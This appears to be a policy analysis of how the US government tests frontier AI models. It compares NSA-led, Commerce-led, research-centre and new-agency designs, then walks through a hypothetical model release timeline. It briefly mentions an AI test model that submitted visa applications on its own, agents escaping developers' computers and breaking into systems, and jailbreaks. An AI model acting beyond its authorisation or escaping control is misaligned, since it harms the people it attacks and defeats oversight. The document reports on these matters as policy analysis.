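Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, but that doesn't put the intelligence agencies in charge of testing. He doesn't command the NSA, and nothing published about the task force gives him the NSA director's power to designate models. His background is in finance and law. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* notes that he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. He has cited the SEC and the Federal Reserve as examples for AI because they worked out ways to manage risk with the firms they regulate. But both can also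 examine unwilling firms, which no agency routinely does to AI developers.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to finish its work, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). By 12 February 2027, it must give Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and jailbreaks, Hindustan Times reported.

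At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a separate risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council will look at three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with military uses, and "model control and accountability". The report's scope is broader than that of the June order, which only directs agencies to measure hacking ability.

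The choice of authors is awkward because, although they know the technology well and the council can only advise, some of them will be assessing risks from their own companies' products. The members Trump appointed in March include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Google co-founder Sergey Brin, according to *Trump Recruits Tech Titans for AI Advisory Council*. Sacks is one of the two co-chairs, according to Particle News' *Trump Names Tech Titans to Science Advisory Council Focused on AI*.

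The task force also wants AI companies to send the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems, according to the White House account quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Michael will build the reporting system, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The joint practices of 16 October already call for companies to report control incidents to CAISI and the NSA's AI centre. A developer that loses control of an agent may therefore have two channels to choose from. The official in charge of one of them used Anthropic's remarks in a negotiation as evidence that the company was a security risk.

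The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". They didn't discuss new laws or rules at the October meeting, so it is unclear what they would do to a company that ignored the warning. On 12 November they discussed standards for developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to a Reuters story summarised in EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

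The task force's members disagree about how much oversight to impose. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles have pushed behind the scenes for some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worry that it would slow developers down. Kupor told Curi that the group might divide AI regulation among several agencies, but that it was too early to know. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objects that the task force's decisions may not last because they will lack the backing of Congress.

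### The September accord

On 29 September, five days before Trump announced the task force, executives from six companies signed a voluntary pledge on AI safety at the White House. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists the companies as Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. They promised outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what their models can do. The pledge appears to have no legal force, although Trump has called it "morally binding". Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the pledge.

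Administration officials and the companies set some dates on 3 December, according to the White House statement that CNA quoted:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways |
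| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance |

Kupor and other officials think audits that go straight to the board could work nearly as well as government oversight, because they have serious consequences under securities law. A director who knows about a bad audit and hides it from investors can expect a lawsuit, so boards have a good reason to read the audits. But securities law protects people who buy shares, so it usually wouldn't help other victims, such as a hospital attacked by an escaped agent.

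AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see and can stop using them, the Associated Press reported in November, so the auditors are less independent than a government tester. An auditor also can't compare a model with what foreign hackers can already do, because only the intelligence agencies have that information. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the AP what role government testing has left if companies are supposed to test themselves or hire someone to do it. The best answer is probably that the government still needs its own view of how dangerous a model is, while an auditor can check whether the company follows its own rules.

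The accord and CAISI's testing agreements cover different sets of companies. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but isn't among the accord's six signatories. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but have no publicly announced agreement with CAISI.

### Where Commerce stands

Commerce has a very small formal role in the new arrangements. It is only a consultant under the June order, it has no task under NSPM-11, and none of the task force's four leaders comes from the department. In its account of the first meeting, the White House named the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission as members of a new enforcement committee, along with unspecified "various agencies".

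In practice, Commerce may be doing much more. Curi's sources said that the voluntary model reviews are "managed within the Commerce Department" and have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That seems to contradict the usual picture of an NSA-led process. Her sources may have meant the tests CAISI runs under its own agreements, or the unpublished framework may give CAISI much of the daily work while the NSA keeps the power to designate models. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Transformer noted reports in July that CAISI would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, and the August leaks described reviewers from several offices. If this explanation is right, Commerce does a lot of the testing but has no formal say in the result.

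CAISI's line of command has also become harder to follow. Formally, its head answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary. CAISI staff now also report informally to a White House office, according to the AP's sources, who didn't identify the office. The White House didn't answer questions about it.

White House officials made the main decisions about Fable and GPT-5.6 with little input from CAISI, and a direct line might get test results to them in time to inform such decisions. But officials could also use it to tone down findings that the industry dislikes, and an informal arrangement leaves few records of who asked for what. The White House has already claimed a presidential privilege over the testing framework, and it could try to do the same with CAISI's advice.

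### Putting an intelligence agency in charge

The Office of the National Cyber Director proposed the fullest version of this in May 2026: a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. The centre could draw on secrets from all the intelligence agencies, so it could assess whether a model would be useful for chemical weapons or terrorism as well as hacking. It would also have less of a conflict of interest than the NSA, because the director's office doesn't break into foreign networks itself. But the office works for agencies that do, and they would want the centre's findings.

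The Commerce Department predicted that companies would stop volunteering their models to intelligence agencies. That hasn't happened so far, since Anthropic and OpenAI took their cryptography findings to the NSA. But they also told Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so this is weak evidence of what they would do if an intelligence agency were the only tester.

The present arrangement is a partial version of this design, because CAISI keeps its own agreements.

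### Commerce in charge, with classified partners

Biden's memorandum used this design, with the NSA and the Energy Department as CAISI's classified partners. Sen. Ted Budd asked for a similar arrangement in his June letter. The Federation of American Scientists proposes going further by enlarging the centre and giving it its own high-security computers, so that it relies less on other agencies.

Under this design, a civilian agency gets a copy of every result only if the partners send them. NSPM-11 ended the duty to share, but a president could restore it without Congress. The president could also let a few CAISI employees with security clearances see the full results, which would be better than sending CAISI a summary that its staff can't check.

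The design would leave Commerce's own conflict of interest, between testing models and promoting their export, as it is.

### Dividing the work by type of risk

Another option is to divide responsibility by subject, with the NSA handling hacking, the Energy Department handling nuclear weapons, and Commerce handling everything else. Kupor's suggestion is broadly similar, though he hasn't described a particular split. The administration's policy framework of March 2026 is also broadly similar, since it urged Congress to let existing agencies set AI standards.

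The split is attractive because it would have each agency test what it understands and would limit the NSA to a subject where it has a clear advantage over everyone else.

But all three agencies would be judging the same model, so someone would have to settle the disagreement if the NSA thought it was too dangerous to release and the other two didn't. The agencies could also repeat one another's work, because each would need a version of the model with its safeguards removed. Each extra copy or account would give thieves another target.

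"Everything else" would also be a difficult job for Commerce. It would include biology, where some of the most relevant knowledge is classified, and loss of control, which overlaps with hacking because an agent that escapes from its developer's computers usually has to break into something. Biden's memorandum divided the secret tests in roughly this way but made one institute the contact for developers, which avoids some of these problems.

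### Research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposed in October to keep the June order but take the assessment out of the NSA's hands. The Defense Department would pick assessors from among the federally funded research and development centres, which are organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts but aren't government agencies. Four candidates already do related work:

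- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute

A centre would assess the model, and cleared government officials would make the final decision. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for federal use, in which an outside assessor examines a service before officials authorise it. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. One criterion might be that a company maintains software most hospitals use.

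The centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The federation concludes that they have no stake in whether a model gets the covered label. That is true of their relationship with developers, but their government work may give them a stake. All four do much of their work for the Defense Department, and the NSA sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An assessor that wants its contract renewed might hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark is wrong. Commerce could reduce this problem by choosing the assessors instead.

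The Federation of American Scientists has separately proposed that Commerce sponsor its own new research centre, the National AI Laboratory, mainly because such a centre can pay more than the civil service does. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much. A research centre can also let people publish their work, which many companies don't allow.

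Recent centres took about 18 months to open after they were first announced, so the new laboratory would open around June 2028 if it were announced in December 2026. The federation suggests that Commerce could start with a few dozen people and a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Software Engineering Institute, by comparison, has about 700 staff and a budget of roughly $130 million. The federation also lists problems elsewhere, including micromanagement by the Energy Department and centres that drifted beyond their original missions.

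NIST could publish the partner criteria much sooner, whoever does the testing. Published criteria would let a bank that didn't get a model find out why, and would make it harder for officials to reject a partner because they dislike the developer.

### CAISI by statute, with more money

Several bills would give Commerce or its testers a firmer footing. The table gives the last status that the sources report:

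| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Establish CAISI in law, raise its funding to $20 million and study whether to move it out of NIST | House Science Committee marked it up in late June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Authorise $100 million for CAISI, move it elsewhere in Commerce and have it license outside auditors | Discussion draft in July 2026 |
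| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act | Require evaluation of certain models before deployment | Introduced in 2025 |
| Bill against distillation attacks | Have NIST write guidance on stopping rivals from copying American models | Announced in October 2026 |

The Congressional Research Service cites the civil rights bill as an example of mandatory testing. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the last bill, which would give Commerce more work without settling who tests models. Any of these bills that haven't passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

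The AI Security and Innovation Act offers a modest $20 million, the most House rules allowed its sponsors to propose under a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. That would double CAISI's budget but leave it with about a quarter of what the British institute gets, and Congress would still have to vote the money separately. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that CAISI would mostly be able to do what it does now, a little better. The legal standing the bill would give CAISI may be more useful than the money. A commerce secretary couldn't close a centre that Congress had established, and people might be more willing to leave a company for a job there.

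Trahan drafted the Great American AI Act with Rep. Jay Obernolte. It would require frontier developers to have an auditor licensed by CAISI, though they wouldn't have to follow the auditor's advice. This would fix one weakness of the September accord, which lets companies hire any auditor they like. The draft would also override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept, which nearly ended its chances in this Congress. Its sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

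Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI to another department, because Commerce's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience handling classified information, and promoting AI exports isn't its job. Moving CAISI to the Defense Department would again put the tester inside a department that buys the models. Transformer didn't expect any move soon.

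A statute wouldn't have kept Collin Burns in his job unless it also limited the president's power to remove him, and it wouldn't guarantee that CAISI could publish. Congress could address the publication problem by requiring a public report on every model CAISI tests, with a classified annex where necessary. It could also require the NSA to send CAISI its results. An executive order could do the same, but the next president could revoke it.

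### A new agency

A new agency could test models without also having to spy, buy weapons or promote exports. Congress could let it require access to a model before release, under published rules and with a right of appeal. Anthropic has asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases, though that power could also go to an existing department. Kevin Hassett's idea of a process like drug approval would require either a new agency or major changes to CAISI.

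The administration opposes this. In its March framework, it told Congress not to create a new AI regulator, and Kupor argues that rigid rules would become outdated immediately. He has a point about rules that name particular tests, since a benchmark can become too easy within months. But Congress can set up an agency and let the agency update its own tests, as Congress does in other technical fields.

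Starting a new agency is the harder problem, because it would need a law, a budget, cleared staff and secure computers before it could test anything. It would probably hire many of its first employees from CAISI, and both agencies could be weaker during the transition. The new agency would still need the NSA to tell it what foreign hackers can do.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Access to secret knowledge | Freedom from conflicts of interest | Public accountability | Developers' willingness to share | Capacity to hire and act fast |
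|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence lead | Strong | Weak at the NSA, somewhat better under the Director of National Intelligence | Weak | Good so far, but under pressure | Fast at the NSA; a new centre would take time |
| Commerce lead with classified partners | Good if partners must share results | Mixed: no spying, but export promotion and controls | Good if CAISI can publish | Good before the Fable letter, less certain since | Weak on the present budget |
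| Split by type of risk | Strong within each field | Mixed | Weak unless one body answers for the whole | Uncertain: several agencies to deal with | Quick to start, slow when agencies disagree |
| Research centres as assessors | Strong at existing defence centres | Fair: no developer money, but defence contracts | Better, if NIST publishes the partner criteria | Uncertain | Good staff and pay; new centres take about 18 months |
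| CAISI by statute, with more money | Weak without classified partners | Mixed: safer from closure, still under the commerce secretary | Good if Congress requires reports | Fairly good | Better, but federal pay caps remain |
| New agency | Weak at first | Potentially the best | Potentially the best | High only if sharing is compulsory or confidential | Slow |

Some of the designs could be combined. Congress could establish CAISI in law, the president could require the NSA to share its results with CAISI, and NIST could publish the partner criteria, all without a new agency. Research centres could supply staff under any of the designs.

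The column on developers' willingness has the least supporting evidence. Five companies signed agreements with CAISI when it had no means of penalizing them, and companies have shared findings with the NSA since June under the threat of export controls. No one has seen how companies behave when they can choose freely between a civilian tester and an intelligence agency.

The first column can also overstate the case for putting an intelligence agency in charge, because requiring the NSA to share its results with another agency provides most of the same benefit.

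### One model, two designs

Suppose a company finishes a model called Osprey on 1 March 2027 and plans to release it on 12 April. Osprey is very good at hacking. It is also good enough at biology to worry specialists, though nobody outside the company knows that yet.

The first design is the NSA-led process in the June order. The second puts Commerce in charge, with partners that handle classified work, roughly as Biden's memorandum intended. We assume in both cases that the company cooperates.

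| Date | NSA lead | Commerce lead with classified partners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The company asks whether Osprey qualifies, and the NSA starts its hacking tests | CAISI gets Osprey and brings in the NSA and the Energy Department. The company can also give it to partners of its choice |
| 15 March | The NSA director designates Osprey, and the government's early access begins | CAISI finds that Osprey answers dangerous biology questions and asks Energy's experts to look at the answers |
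| 22 March | Government access continues | The NSA and Energy send CAISI their findings |
| 29 March | Trusted partners get Osprey, if the company has limited government access to two weeks | CAISI gives the company one set of findings on hacking and biology |
| 12 April | Planned release | Planned release |

Under the NSA-led design, the government's full 30 days would end on 14 April, two days after Osprey's planned release, leaving the partners no time to repair their software. The company therefore has to delay the release or offer the government less time. In the table it offers two weeks, which leaves the partners another two.

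The biological danger is easier to miss, because the order provides only for hacking tests, though the framework may add others. CAISI could find the danger if the company also sent it the model under the separate agreement between them. But nothing would require CAISI to tell the NSA, or the NSA to wait for CAISI.

Hacking and biological risks call for different responses. Defenders should get a model that is good at hacking as early as possible, since they can use it to find and repair flaws. Nobody can immunize people against a new pathogen in two weeks, so it makes sense to limit who can use the model's biology capabilities. A bank doesn't need those capabilities to check its software. The company could give the bank a version that blocks biology questions, but only if someone has noticed the biological risk before the partners get access.

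The Commerce-led design makes that more likely, because one agency sees both sets of results. It also gives defenders up to six weeks with the model instead of two. The extra time helps them defend against hacking but creates a biology risk, since partners could have an unfiltered version for two weeks before CAISI notices the danger. The company could avoid this by blocking biology questions for partners from the start.

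This version also depends on partners working unusually quickly. Biden's memorandum gave agencies 30 days to share their findings. If the NSA had finished testing on 22 March and taken the full 30 days, CAISI would have received the results on 21 April, nine days after the release. The memorandum only called for a plan for classified biological tests, so the Energy Department's experts might not have had a test ready. With its present staff, CAISI might not have started on 1 March.

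The formal decisions fall to different people:

| Decision | NSA lead | Commerce lead with classified partners |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model is dangerous enough for special treatment | NSA director, for hacking | CAISI advises, using its partners' results |
| Who gets the model first | The company and the government together | The company |
| What to fix before release | The company | The company |
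| Whether to release on 12 April | The company | The company |
| Whether to stop the release | The commerce secretary, through export controls | The commerce secretary, through export controls |

Even under the NSA-led design, the commerce secretary is the only official who has forced a developer to withdraw a model. If the NSA thought Osprey should stay off the market and the company disagreed, the NSA would have to persuade him to send another letter. Under the June order, he might never have seen the NSA's test results.
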